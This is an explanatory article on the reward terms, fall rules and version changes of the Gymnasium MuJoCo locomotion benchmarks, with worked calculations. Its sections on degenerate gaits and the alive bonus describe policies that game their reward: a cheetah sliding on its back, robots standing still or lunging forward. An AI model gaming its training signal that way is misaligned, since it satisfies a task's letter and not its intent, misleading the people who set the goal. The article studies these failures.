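# Reward terms and termination rules in the Gym and MuJoCo locomotion tasks, and how revisions changed them

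## The locomotion tasks and their reward formulas

Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid and Swimmer are standard test tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Each task is named after the simulated robot it uses. The program controls the robot's motors, and the goal is to travel as fast as possible in one direction. OpenAI released the tasks in 2016 as part of Gym, a free software library. The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit, now maintains them in a successor library, Gymnasium, and says that hundreds if not thousands of academic papers use them.

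Most of those papers compare learning algorithms by one number per run, the sum of a reward formula over at most a thousand short steps. The formula always includes forward speed. Depending on the task, it may also include a bonus for not having fallen and penalties for effort or hard contacts. In four of the six tasks, a separate rule stops the run after a fall. No term measures whether the robot walks, hops or runs, so a robot can score well without a recognizable gait. Changing one coefficient can also change what a score means.

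### Policies, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. A policy, usually a neural network, takes an observation and outputs an action. For these robots, the observation consists mainly of joint angles and velocities, and the action is a list of numbers, one per motor. The simulator then advances the simulation by a fraction of a second and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

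One run from the starting pose to its end is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Learning algorithms usually maximise a slightly different quantity. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, write it as

η(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed from t = 0 to T

Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, T is the step limit and E is the average over many episodes. The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Duan and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its full value. They trained on the discounted sum and reported undiscounted returns, which is still the usual practice.

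An episode terminates when the robot reaches a certain state, typically a fall, and is truncated at a time limit, which is 1,000 steps in these tasks. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* why an algorithm has to distinguish the two. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards still to come. After a termination no more rewards can come, so the value is zero. After a truncation the robot could have carried on, so the algorithm should use its own estimate of the rewards that would have followed. None of the six tasks subtracts points for a fall, but the robot loses the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode.

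Many programmers got this wrong for years because Gym used a single "done" flag for both endings and put the reason in a side field that was easy to miss. In July 2022, the developers checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known algorithm, and found that only one handled the difference correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* post. Gym 0.26 replaced the flag with two, one for each kind of ending. The mistake matters most in HalfCheetah and Swimmer, where every episode ends by truncation. An algorithm that treats "done" as termination will learn that a robot still moving well at step 1,000 can earn no further reward.

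### The simulator and the libraries

All six robots are simulated in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how linked rigid bodies move under gravity, motor forces and collisions. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven Gymnasium tasks built on it. Besides the six locomotion tasks, there are two pole-balancing tasks, two robot-arm tasks and one in which a humanoid has to stand up.

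*Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2021) announced that DeepMind had bought MuJoCo in October 2021 and made it free to use. The full source code followed in May 2022, according to *Open-sourcing MuJoCo* (Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool, 2022). The 2021 announcement warns that when a simulator takes physical shortcuts, an optimising program soon finds and exploits them. MuJoCo reduces this risk by implementing the full equations of motion, but better physics doesn't stop a program from exploiting a loophole in a task's reward formula.

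The Farama Foundation (2022) recounts that OpenAI put few resources into Gym after its release and that by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. In early 2021 OpenAI handed the code to outside volunteers, who set up the foundation in October 2022 and moved development to a renamed copy, Gymnasium. Its first version was otherwise identical to Gym at the time. Gymnasium is still being developed, and version 1.3.0 was released in April 2026, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

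In both libraries, tasks are called environments and have a version number in their names, as in Ant-v5. Towers and colleagues write that, by convention, any change to an environment's behaviour should raise that number. Gymnasium 1.0.0, released in October 2024, introduced version 5 of the locomotion tasks. Some defaults in earlier versions differ from those given below.

### Six robots and where they came from

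Hopper is a one-legged robot made of a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot, joined by three motorised hinges. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can tip forwards or backwards but not sideways. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page traces the design to "Infinite Horizon Model Predictive Control for Nonlinear Periodic Tasks", a 2011 paper by Erez, Tassa and Todorov. Hopper is now a standard test of learning, but it was first used to test model predictive control, which plans ahead with a known model of the robot. Walker2d adds a second leg, giving it seven body parts and six hinges, according to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page.

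HalfCheetah also moves in a vertical plane. It has a long body with one front leg and one back leg, and six motors drive the thighs, shins and feet. The task is based on Wawrzyński's "A Cat-Like Robot Real-Time Learning to Run", according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page.

Swimmer is a three-link chain with two motors. It moves through a two-dimensional pool by pushing against the fluid's drag. The Farama Foundation's *Swimmer* page credits Rémi Coulom's PhD thesis on reinforcement learning and motor control. Duan and colleagues rate it the simplest of their locomotion tasks because the swimmer cannot fall over or get irrecoverably stuck.

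Ant and Humanoid move in three dimensions. Ant has a torso and four legs with eight motors. It stands 75 cm tall and weighs about 0.9 kg, according to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page. Schulman, Moritz, Levine, Jordan and Abbeel introduced it in their 2015 paper on generalized advantage estimation, a method for making policy updates less noisy. Humanoid has two legs, two arms and 17 motors. It goes back to a 2012 paper by Tassa, Erez and Todorov on planning complex movements in real time, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page.

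In 2016, the year Gym came out, Duan and colleagues included versions of all these robots in rllab, a benchmark of 31 control tasks. Its reward formulas differ from Gym's. The rllab walker earned no bonus for staying up, and the ant's bonus was 0.05 per step, compared with 1 in today's Gymnasium. Episodes in rllab lasted at most 500 steps. A walker score from rllab and a Walker2d score from Gymnasium are therefore different measurements.

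The fall limits have proved more durable, and those for the hopper, the walker and the ant are the same numbers in version 5. (The rllab paper prints one of the hopper's limits backwards. As written, the episode ends when the body's pitch is *below* 0.2 radians, which would stop an upright robot on its first step.)

The robot models have hardly changed either. The Farama Foundation dates them to around 2012 and concedes that they are unrealistic compared with actual robots. That is a fair objection to using them for robotics research, but it matters less for comparing algorithms, which mainly requires that everyone run the same task.

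### The version 5 formulas

One expression covers all six tasks:

reward = w_f · Δx/dt + h − w_c · ‖a‖² − contact cost

The forward reward is w_f Δx/dt, where w_f is a weight, Δx is the distance the robot moves along the x axis during one environment step, and dt is the simulated duration of that step. Δx is measured at the torso in Hopper and at the centre of mass in Humanoid. The alive bonus h is a constant added for every step on which the robot counts as healthy, meaning it has not fallen. The control cost is a weight w_c times ‖a‖², the sum of the squared entries of the action. Only Ant and Humanoid have a contact cost, which grows with the square of the external forces on the body up to a cap.

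These are the version 5 defaults. Heights refer to the torso and are in metres.

| Task | Forward weight | Alive bonus | Control-cost weight | Contact-cost weight | Healthy range | dt (s) | Actuators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | height above 0.7; torso angle between −0.2 and 0.2 rad; other state values between −100 and 100 | 0.008 | 3 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | height 0.8 to 2.0; torso angle −1 to 1 rad | 0.008 | 6 |
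| HalfCheetah | 1 | none | 0.1 | none | none | 0.05 | 6 |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | height 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Humanoid | 1.25 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | height 1.0 to 2.0 | 0.015 | 17 |
| Swimmer | 1 | none | 0.0001 | none | none | 0.04 | 2 |

HalfCheetah and Swimmer have blank entries because the documentation gives their reward as only forward reward minus control cost and states that the robot "never terminates". A HalfCheetah on its back therefore keeps earning reward for any forward speed until step 1,000.

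An episode ends if Hopper leans more than about 11 degrees either way, or if Walker2d leans more than about 57. Ant and Humanoid have no angle limit, but they must stay within a permitted range of heights, and Ant's state values must also stay finite.

The control-cost weights for Swimmer and Ant differ by a factor of 5,000, so it makes little sense to speak of a single control penalty across these tasks. Each entry of the action must lie between −1 and 1 for five of the robots, but between −0.4 and 0.4 for Humanoid, which limits how large Humanoid's squared actions can get.

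Then there is dt. A full episode has 1,000 steps everywhere, but that is 8 simulated seconds for Hopper and Walker2d, 15 for Humanoid, 40 for Swimmer and 50 for HalfCheetah and Ant. The discount factor counts steps and ignores seconds. With γ = 0.99, the 100 steps over which a reward loses 63% of its weight cover 0.8 seconds of hopping or 5 seconds of a cheetah's run. (Anyone who checks Humanoid's dt will find a simulator step of 0.001 s on its page. The multiplication beside it uses 0.003 s, and five of those give the 0.015 s in the table.)

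These weights are defaults. A user can change each one with a single argument when creating the environment, but the name stays Ant-v5, so a paper that gives only the name does not fully specify its task.

### One step of Hopper by hand

Suppose Hopper's torso moves from x = 3.000 m to x = 3.016 m during one environment step, while each of the three motors receives an action of 0.5. The torso is upright and well above 0.7 m.

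- Forward reward: 0.016 / 0.008 = 2, the speed in metres per second.
- Alive bonus: 1.
- Control cost: 0.001 × (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.001 × 0.75 = 0.00075.

The reward is 1 + 2 − 0.00075 = 2.99925. A robot that kept this up for the whole episode would cover 16 metres in 8 seconds and finish with a return of 2,999.25. The Farama Foundation lists Hopper's reward threshold, the return at which the task counts as solved, as 3,800. To reach it without falling, the robot has to average slightly more than 2.8 m/s.

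If the torso tips to 0.21 radians on that same step and everything else stays the same, the robot is no longer healthy. Version 5 then drops the alive bonus, so the reward is 1.99925, and the episode terminates. If this happens on step 100, the robot misses the remaining 900 steps at about 3 points each, or roughly 2,700 points.

The torso would earn the same forward reward for covering these 16 millimetres in a hop, a slide along the ground or the first moments of a fall. A degenerate gait is behaviour that scores well under the reward but is not the locomotion the designers wanted. For example, a robot can stand still and collect the alive bonus on every timestep, or it can dive forward, gain a short burst of forward reward and end the episode on the ground.

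Duan and colleagues ran into both kinds in 2016. They describe staying at the origin and diving slowly forward as apparent local optima early in training, where small changes to the policy bring no improvement even though a steady gait would earn far more. Robots trained with REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms in their comparison, tended to jump forward and fall over. On the walker, REINFORCE averaged a return of 506.5 over the course of training, while TNPG and TRPO, two methods that limit how far the policy can change in one update, averaged 1,382.6 and 1,193.8 under the same reward formula. The learning algorithm is therefore partly responsible for the jumping and falling, and an odd gait does not by itself prove that the reward is faulty.

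## The forward-velocity reward and the gaits it accepts

At each environment step, the forward reward depends on speed. Over a whole episode, its sum depends only on distance. If x₀ is the robot's starting position and x_T its position after T steps, the undiscounted sum is

Σₜ w_f · (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)/dt = w_f · (x_T − x₀)/dt, summed from t = 0 to T − 1

The forward rewards over an episode form a telescoping sum. Each position between the first and the last is added as the end of one step and subtracted as the start of the next, so it cancels. The total is the net displacement times w_f/dt, which means each metre of net forward displacement adds w_f/dt to the reward.

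| Task | w_f / dt | Points per metre | Metres for 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d | 1 / 0.008 | 125 | 8 |
| Humanoid | 1.25 / 0.015 | about 83 | 12 |
| Swimmer | 1 / 0.04 | 25 | 40 |
| HalfCheetah, Ant | 1 / 0.05 | 20 | 50 |

The hopper in the worked example covered 16 metres, so 2,000 of its 2,999.25 points came from distance. Hopper earns more per metre than Ant only because its time steps are shorter. At 1 m/s both robots earn 1 point per step, but Hopper takes 125 steps to cover a metre and Ant takes 20.

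Two episodes with the same start and finish therefore earn the same total forward reward, whatever the robot did on the way. Rocking back and forth gains nothing, because each backward movement cancels a forward one. The expression doesn't include posture, symmetry, use of the feet or the direction the body faces. An ant can face sideways or backwards as it moves along the x axis and still earn the full forward reward. If its path is 30 degrees off the axis, it still earns 87% of that reward (the cosine of 30 degrees).

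In four of the tasks, the fall rule and the alive bonus exclude some of these gaits. HalfCheetah has neither, so it tests the forward reward alone, apart from a modest control cost.

### HalfCheetah on its back

The policy's observations include the angle of the cheetah's body, but the reward doesn't depend on it. The control cost subtracts at most 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points per step, so a cheetah that slides on its back at 2 m/s earns at least 1,400 points over 1,000 steps.

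Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, shows a HalfCheetah that learned to move forward while lying on its back, and guesses how this happened. Early random movements probably favoured falling forward over standing still. Once the policy fell forward reliably, it found a single hard push that produced a backflip and slightly more reward. After that, the cheetah kept landing on its back, where it was easier to learn to wriggle forward than to get up and run.

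Irpan calls the upside-down cheetah a poor local optimum, the result of exploring too little, rather than reward hacking. He keeps that term for clever solutions that earn more reward than the intended one. The cheetah roughly fits the looser description that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) use in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour: a system games its training signal when it satisfies the letter of a task without solving it as desired.

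Simple arithmetic supports Irpan's view that the reward permits sliding but doesn't favor it over running. Suppose a cheetah on its back can either slide at 2 m/s or spend 50 steps getting up, earning nothing, and then run at 9.7 m/s, a speed that trained policies do reach. Ignoring control penalties, sliding earns 2,000 points over the episode, while getting up and running earns about 9,200. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the totals are 200 and 587, so running still earns more. However, the policy gets the higher reward only after it has learned both to stand up and to run, and failed attempts to stand reduce the distance it covers in the meantime. Irpan shows a single run, which isn't enough to establish how often policies settle on sliding.

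*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) describes another odd gait in Brax, a different physics simulator, where the HalfCheetah by default pushes itself along off its back knee instead of running on its feet. Increasing the number of physics steps per action in the paper's own version made this worse. That suggests the simulator's details affect which gait the robot learns when the reward doesn't depend on how it uses its feet.

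Researchers who care about posture have had to define it themselves. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a study of robots that request a reset when they get stuck, labelled a cheetah irreversibly stuck once its orientation passed 2π/3 radians, or 120 degrees. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) set Ant's alive bonus, control cost and contact cost to zero, so that only movement along x was rewarded. It also replaced the usual fall rule so that the ant could recover from a fall, and ended an episode only after the ant had spent a second upside down, with its torso tilted by more than 2.7 radians (about 155 degrees).

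Walker2d gives a similar result when its reward depends only on position. In *Direct then Diffuse* (2021), a walker had to get past x = 4 but did not have to stand, and it sometimes got there by crawling. The usual version of that goal task requires less distance, x = 1, but gives the reward only if the walker is standing.

### No ceiling on speed

The forward reward increases linearly with speed and has no upper limit. In HalfCheetah, each additional metre per second of average speed adds 1,000 points to a full episode, whether the robot goes from 1 m/s to 2 or from 15 to 16. The DeepMind Control Suite, by contrast, gives no additional reward for speed above a target.

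A HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps, so dividing the return by 1,000 and adding back the average control cost per step, which is at most 0.6, gives the average speed in m/s. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, trained a HalfCheetah-v5 policy with TD3, a widely used learning algorithm, and measured an average return of 9,668 over five episodes. The policy therefore averaged 9.7 to 10.3 m/s, roughly the pace of a world-class sprinter, and covered about 500 metres in each 50-second episode.

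Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists higher top returns of 14,845 for version 5, 17,433 for version 4 and 18,165 for version 2. If those runs used the default weights, the cheetahs averaged at least 14.8, 17.4 and 18.2 m/s (the last is about 65 km/h). These figures are second-hand, so they are more useful as a guide to scale than as records. For comparison, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2017) tested four algorithms on version 1 and reported average returns from 1,254.5 to 5,037, or roughly 1.3 to 5 m/s.

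The formula does little to discourage reaching such speeds with a violent gait. Driving all six motors at full strength for an entire episode subtracts 600 points, the same as running 0.6 m/s slower throughout. Any change of gait that adds more speed than that raises the total reward, even if it takes the motors from idle to their limits. HalfCheetah also has no contact penalty, so it loses no points for slamming its feet into the ground.

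The main limit on the cheetah's gait is the risk of falling. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) found in *GEP-PG* that a cheetah running too fast might fall, and that its score then dropped suddenly. They call this a "gradient cliff" because the best policies sit right next to much worse ones. The reward discourages unstable running only through the distance the robot loses after falling, so a stable gait loses nothing for being ugly or jarring.

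### Which point on the robot counts

A robot's parts can move at different speeds, so a forward-velocity reward has to specify which point to measure. Hopper uses the torso and Humanoid uses the centre of mass. For HalfCheetah and Swimmer, the Farama Foundation's documentation gives the point as the front "tip". Ant uses the torso by default, but version 5 added a `main_body` argument that lets users choose another part, mainly for custom robot models.

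When the reward is based on the torso's movement, a robot can earn a little without taking a step. Hopper's torso starts 1.25 metres up. If the whole robot tips forward rigidly about its foot, the torso moves about 0.25 metres before its tilt reaches the 0.2-radian limit, which earns 31 points. Ant can also gain reward in mid-air by swinging its legs backwards. The legs make up 64% of its mass, so the swing pushes the torso forwards without moving the robot's centre of mass.

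Measuring forward velocity at the centre of mass prevents Humanoid from gaining reward by flinging an arm forward in mid-air. Forces between body parts can't move the centre of mass, so Humanoid has to push against the ground (or fall) to change its forward speed.

Over a full episode, the choice of which point on the body to measure matters less than these examples suggest. Two points on the same body can never end up more than about a body length apart, and a robot has to reverse a swing before repeating it, which cancels the reward from the swing. The one-time gain matters when the episode is short or when the algorithm gives early rewards much more weight than later ones.

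In tasks without this cancellation, rewarding the motion of the wrong point can spoil the whole behaviour. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025) describes a one-legged robot learning to do a front flip. When the reward was the angular velocity of the robot's base, the policy straightened its folded knee, which spun the base at 8.7 rad/s while the body as a whole rotated at only 4.8 rad/s. When the reward was whole-body rotation, the robot learned to bend its knee and tuck in flight, which raised its rotation from 7.4 rad/s at take-off to 10.6 rad/s. Irpan retells a simpler case, in which researchers rewarded a robot arm for raising the bottom face of a Lego block and the arm learned to tip the block over.

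### Swimmer and the discount factor

Swimmer is an example of a task that a one-off gain can dominate. Its control cost is at most 0.2 points per episode, so the score is almost entirely distance. Yet for years, different families of methods got very different scores on it.

*Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues, 2022) surveyed papers that compared reinforcement learning with direct policy search. Direct policy search tries changes to a policy's parameters and judges each version by its score for the whole episode. It easily passed 300, and the best published score was 362, while deep reinforcement learning barely reached 100 and often got stuck at around 40. At 25 points per metre, the best swimmer covered about 14.5 metres, and those stuck at around 40 points covered about 1.6 metres.

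They then plotted the swimmer's speed over 1,000 steps for three typical behaviours. A snake-like wave kept a steady speed. The other two began with a burst faster than the wave ever reached, but were much slower afterwards. One folded the body into a U shape that could produce no more thrust, so its speed soon fell to zero.

Franceschetti and colleagues blame the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of the episode has 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, times the weight of one at the start. When they discounted the speeds at this rate, throwing the tail forward and then staying stuck scored higher than swimming like a snake. With γ = 0.99999, swimming scored higher. The learning algorithms had maximised the discounted sum well, but researchers had graded them on the undiscounted one. Direct search avoids the mismatch because it uses the undiscounted return throughout.

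The telescoping sum makes the size of this effect clear. With a discount factor, the positions no longer cancel. Setting x₀ = 0 and w_f = 1 and rearranging gives

Σₜ γᵗ · (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)/dt = (1/dt) · [ γᵀ⁻¹ · x_T + (1 − γ) · Σₛ γˢ⁻¹ · xₛ ], with s running from 1 to T − 1

The weights inside the square brackets add up to 1, so the discounted total is a weighted average of the robot's positions, divided by dt. With γ = 0.99, half the weight falls on the first 69 steps, less than 3 seconds of a 40-second swim. The final position, which alone determines the undiscounted sum, has almost no weight.

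A swimmer that moves steadily at 0.36 m/s has a discounted return of 0.36 × 100 = 36. A swimmer that lunges 1.44 metres at once and never moves again also gets 1.44 × 25 = 36, although the steady swimmer travels ten times as far. The lunge's undiscounted return is also 36, close to the score of 40 at which many learning runs stuck. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the steady swimmer's discounted return to about 343 and leaves the lunge's at 36.

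Franceschetti and colleagues tried that discount factor with four standard algorithms, TRPO, TD3, SAC and TQC. All four scored above 300, though two were somewhat unstable. They took the low scores from other people's papers instead of running the same set-ups at 0.99. The training runs alone therefore don't isolate the effect of the discount factor, and the weighted speed curves are stronger evidence.

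Whether scores were low also depended on the algorithm. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues measured an average return of 214 for TRPO on Swimmer-v1, against 107 for PPO, 50 for ACKTR and 31 for DDPG. They also noticed a bad gait, with a return of about 130, in which the swimmer curled up and flailed. A learning curve that climbs to 130 looks like progress, so they advise researchers to show videos of the learned behaviour along with the returns.

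The same problem affects a planner that doesn't learn a policy. *Learn a Prior for RHEA for Better Online Planning* (2019) tested RHEA, which searches over short sequences of future actions, on Swimmer-v2. Closing the "legs" (the outer links) made the swimmer accelerate and brought large immediate rewards. The swimmer then had to open them again to move further, but plain RHEA didn't open them far enough and got stuck. A version guided by earlier experience escaped with one swimming cycle at a cumulative reward of about 33. This fits the same explanation, since a short planning horizon also favours early gains.

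A different remedy leaves the discount factor alone and moves the measured point. Franceschetti and colleagues locate it at the swimmer's "neck", the joint behind the front link, and point out that throwing the tail forward has little effect on the speed of the head. Wang and Ba measured speed at the head in a 2019 paper, and the local optimum disappeared. (The Farama Foundation's "front tip" sounds like the head already. If it were, this remedy would change nothing, so "neck" is probably the better description.)

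### Why keep the term so simple?

The forward reward takes one subtraction and one division to compute. Exact positions are available in a simulator, which Irpan gives as a reason the MuJoCo tasks are popular. A physical robot would need sensors good enough to track the same quantity.

The forward-velocity reward also makes learning easy, because even a clumsy lurch forward earns something. With a reward only at the finish line, an untrained policy would have nothing to learn from. Irpan acknowledges this advantage but adds that such rewards can bias learning, as rewarding the cheetah's lurches did. The usual alternative is to add terms and adjust their weights until the robot moves as intended, which he calls "a very unfulfilling fight".

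The designer can also use the same expression for a robot with one leg, four legs or none, without specifying what good running looks like. This is an advantage in a test of learning algorithms, because a reward that described the gait in detail would supply part of what the algorithm is supposed to learn.

Ordinary gaits often emerge anyway. When Yasui and colleagues analysed their fast HalfCheetah, they grouped 5,000 recorded states by similarity and by how predictably one group led to the next. They found ten phases that recurred in a nearly regular cycle, with some branching. The reward has no term for rhythm, but fast, stable running on two legs seems to require it.

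*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) argues for a simple reward. It used one based mainly on velocity along the x axis and varied the terrain instead. The simulated robots learned to jump across gaps and run slalom courses, and on every terrain some of the humanoids performed well and moved in a visually pleasing way. But the humanoid also tended to exploit gaps in the task specification or get stuck in local optima, which produced gaits the researchers found entertaining and "visually unsatisfactory". Results varied widely between random seeds with the same settings, so a humanoid's gait depended partly on chance.

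## The alive bonus and the policy of standing still

Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid give the robot an alive bonus at each step (5 points in Humanoid, 1 in the others). The bonus makes diving forward a poor way to score, because the dive ends the episode and the robot loses the remaining bonuses. But the robot doesn't have to move to collect the bonus, and some learning algorithms get stuck on policies that stand still for the whole episode.

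### Why a constant matters only when episodes can end early

If all episodes last T steps, adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises every policy's return by cT and its discounted return by c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). Both increases are the same for every policy, so an alive bonus in HalfCheetah or Swimmer would raise all the scores without changing the ranking of policies.

When a fall can end the episode, a bonus of c per step favours policies that last longer, because a policy that falls after n steps collects only cn. For example, ignoring control costs, a hopper that moves at 2 m/s and falls after 100 steps earns 200 points without the bonus, while one that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns 0. With a bonus of 1 per step, they earn 300 and 1,000, so standing still scores higher.

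The sign of the constant also matters. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes termination as a move into an absorbing state, which the robot can never leave and where every step gives zero reward. Termination therefore lowers the total reward if the robot would otherwise keep earning positive rewards, but raises it if those rewards would be negative, in which case the best policy may be to fall as soon as possible.

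*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, reduces this problem to three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. In one version every reward is +1, so the agent should keep alternating, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should end the episode. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards long episodes does well on the first version and badly on the second.

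Whether an agent benefits from staying upright depends on the sign of its total reward per step, including penalties. Without an alive bonus, a Humanoid that stands still earns no forward reward and loses up to 0.27 points per step for the effort of balancing. Until it learns to walk, falling over is the better policy because it ends the episode and stops the penalties.

Imitation learning provides some evidence that the sign of the reward alone can drive behaviour. In one common method, a classifier estimates how closely each step resembles an expert's, and a formula converts that estimate into a reward. One popular formula always gives a positive reward, and another always gives a negative one. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the positive formula works as an alive bonus whatever the classifier has learned, so a good score in a balancing task doesn't prove that the classifier works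 well.

The same formula fails when the task is to reach a goal quickly. In one worked example, a program two moves from the goal can go there directly or take a detour that repeats the first move. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns more reward only if the first move earns less than about 2% of what the final move earns. The classifier gives the first move 63% of the final move's reward, so the detour earns more. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the same problem in small navigation tasks, where programs given positive rewards failed to learn and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards produced shorter episodes but lowered the success rate in tasks with several ways to end an episode.

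### The bonus as a fine for falling

There is another way to write the alive bonus that makes its size easier to judge. Let h be the bonus per step and n the number of steps before a fall. Treating the time limit as a mere interruption, the discounted sum of the bonuses is

h · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) = h/(1 − γ) − γⁿ · h/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the value of surviving forever, which is the same for every policy. The second term is a penalty of h/(1 − γ) when the robot falls. With γ = 0.99, the bonus is equivalent to a penalty of 100 points in Hopper and 500 in Humanoid. (Stopping the sum at 1,000 steps would change these values by less than 0.01%.) Without discounting, the penalty is h for every step left in the episode, so it shrinks as the time limit approaches.

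Replacing the alive bonus with an equally large penalty for falling doesn't remove the incentive to stand still, because the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Adding a constant to the reward can still change how fast an algorithm learns. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) studied this effect in value-based learning, where a network estimates how much reward each action will lead to. A positive constant doesn't change the best policy in that setting, but it raises the true values above the network's initial estimates. Actions the program hasn't tried then look worse than those it has, so it explores less. Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. An algorithm of this kind might therefore stick with standing for longer when the reward contains a large bonus.

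*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) similarly argues that counting future reward after a fall as zero steers exploration away from falls when rewards are positive and towards them when rewards are negative. Users who don't know this can introduce the bias when they choose their reward terms.

### What standing still is worth

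The version 5 weights make it possible to convert the bonus into distance and speed.

| Task | Bonus per step | Standing for 1,000 steps | Forward travel worth the same | Speed at which forward reward equals the bonus | Endless survival at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d | 1 | 1,000 | 8 m | 1 m/s | 100 |
| Ant | 1 | 1,000 | 50 m | 1 m/s | 100 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,000 | 60 m | 4 m/s | 500 |

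The control cost reduces these totals by at most 3 points in Hopper and 272 in Humanoid. The robot can also add a little to its total at the end of an episode. Mania, Guy and Recht note in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) that a Humanoid that stands for most of an episode and then falls forward at the end scores more than 5,000.

Humanoid's alive bonus is by far the largest relative to its reward for speed. The humanoid has to run at 4 m/s before its forward reward equals the bonus. At a walking pace of 1 m/s, the bonus makes up 80% of its reward.

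Standing still is nevertheless far from the best policy. A humanoid that walks at 1 m/s for the whole episode earns 6,250 points, and the fastest policies earn much more. Mania and colleagues report a best average return of 11,600 for Humanoid. At most 5,000 of those points can be bonus, so the robot covered at least 79 metres in 15 seconds, or about 5.3 m/s. Their best walker averaged 11,389, which by the same reasoning means a speed of at least 10.4 m/s.

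### Why a search reaches standing first

An untrained policy usually falls within moments, and the easiest way to increase its reward is to fall later. The humanoid earns 5 points for each step it stays on its feet, the same as for moving 6 centimetres forward. A small change to the policy that stiffens the legs and delays the fall by ten steps adds 50 points. A change that makes the robot lurch 10 centimetres further adds about 8, and may make it fall sooner. Training therefore tends to improve balance before movement.

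Once the robot can stand for 1,000 time steps, it collects every available alive bonus, and only forward movement can raise its score. But a robot that has just learned to stand will probably fall when it tries to walk. A humanoid walking at 1 m/s earns 6.25 points per time step, while standing for the whole episode earns 5,000 points. It therefore has to stay up for more than 800 time steps, or 12 seconds, to score higher than it would by standing. At 2 m/s it needs 667 time steps. A hopper moving at 1 m/s needs more than 500.

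The alive bonus makes standing still a local optimum. Small changes to the policy either leave the robot standing, with almost no gain, or make it fall and lose thousands of points. Better policies exist, but the search has to pass through worse ones to reach them. Without the bonus, standing earns nothing, so even a short stumble forward earns more.

Discounting considerably reduces how long an agent must walk without falling to score more than it would by standing still. With γ = 0.99, a humanoid walking at 1 m/s has to stay up for only 161 steps, or 2.4 seconds, for its discounted return to exceed that of standing forever. A hopper moving at the same speed needs 69 steps. An algorithm that maximises discounted reward could therefore start to favour walking much earlier than one that compares whole-episode returns. This may help explain why the clearest reports of standing still come from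 whole-episode methods, though none of the experiments below isolates the effect of discounting.

### Random search and the motionless humanoid

Mania and colleagues wanted to know how simple an algorithm could be and still solve the locomotion tasks. They used linear policies, which multiply the robot's observations by a matrix to get the action, with no neural network. Their algorithm, augmented random search (ARS), starts with a matrix of zeros and picks random directions in which to change its entries. For each direction, it runs one episode with the matrix nudged that way and one with it nudged the opposite way. It then moves the matrix towards the nudges that produced higher returns, in proportion to the difference in return.

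The full version also rescales the observations so that no single quantity dominates, divides each update by the standard deviation of the returns, and can drop directions in which neither nudge scored well. Returns vary more as training proceeds, because a small change to a good Humanoid policy can make the robot fall early. Without the division, steps at iteration 300 would have been about a thousand times larger than at the start.

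With the standard reward, ARS found policies that kept the robots standing still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues call these likely local optima and attribute them to the alive bonus, which discourages policies that fall early, although a search needs to try such policies before it finds one that walks. They subtracted the bonus during training but evaluated with the default reward, so their scores remained comparable with other researchers'.

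After that change, ARS reached a return of over 11,500 on Humanoid, the highest reported at the time. Across 100 random seeds, its median time to reach 6,000 was 21 minutes on a machine with 48 processors, while TRPO took about a day. ARS trained good policies on about 70% of the seeds for most tasks, but on only 20% for Walker2d.

Removing the alive bonus got the robots moving, but it did not make their gaits look normal. On some seeds the humanoid hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion, and these were the seeds on which training was slow. Any of these gaits can earn the forward reward, and removing the bonus did not change that.

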